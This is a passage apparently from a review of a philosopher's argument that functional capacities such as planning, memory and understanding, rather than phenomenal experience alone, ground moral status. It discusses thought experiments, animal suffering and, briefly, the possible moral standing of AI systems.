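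Giving more weight to beings with richer experiences might not solve this, because people may not have the richest experiences. Mantis shrimps have 12 to 16 types of light-sensitive cell, while people have three for colour vision. Levy adds that the approach might rank some people below others. His own experiences, apart from pain, seem to him fainter than other people's, but he doesn't accept that this makes him count for less.

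Levy then examines arguments that only phenomenal consciousness can give a being its special moral status. One is based on privacy, since nobody else can have a person's experiences. Levy answers that access consciousness, the availability of information for thought and action, is just as private. If he is thinking about giraffes, nobody else will know unless he tells them, whether or not the thought feels like anything. Another argument is that people are responsible for their words only if they experience themselves as endorsing them. Levy imagines Donald, who behaves normally although his phenomenal consciousness comes and goes. Donald often makes racist remarks and stands by them. It would be absurd to excuse him for the remarks he made while he was experiencing nothing.

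The philosopher Uriah Kriegel uses a different thought experiment, in which God offers someone enormous success in exchange for all their future experience. Kriegel thinks a life without experience would have no value for the person living it. Levy suspects this intuition depends on culture, because the Greeks of Homer's time are widely thought to have valued glory above life. This is weak evidence, as he partly recognises. The Greeks could have seen the loss of all experience as a kind of death and still thought glory was worth dying for.

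Levy's replies do more to weaken the claim that experience is necessary for moral status than to show that functional capacities are enough without it. He concludes only that experience may be sufficient for some moral value, but may be unnecessary and may contribute relatively little to how much a being counts overall. He also notes that if functional capacities are what matter, people may have good reason to treat AI systems as moral beings long before anyone settles whether those systems have experiences.

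This approach suits a continuous series of animals, because planning, memory and understanding vary gradually and scientists can test for them. How much a being counts could then increase smoothly, even if consciousness had a sharp threshold. But it doesn't solve the problem of large numbers, since billions of insects with a little memory could together still outweigh a person.

It also works less well for suffering than for other harms. A mouse can't make long-term plans, so death may deprive it of less than it deprives a person. But Levy suggests that an animal may suffer more than a person from the same injury because it can't understand that the pain will soon pass. He also says that pain seems bad to him largely because of how it feels, so even on his view, it matters whether a worm feels anything when it recoils from a hot needle.
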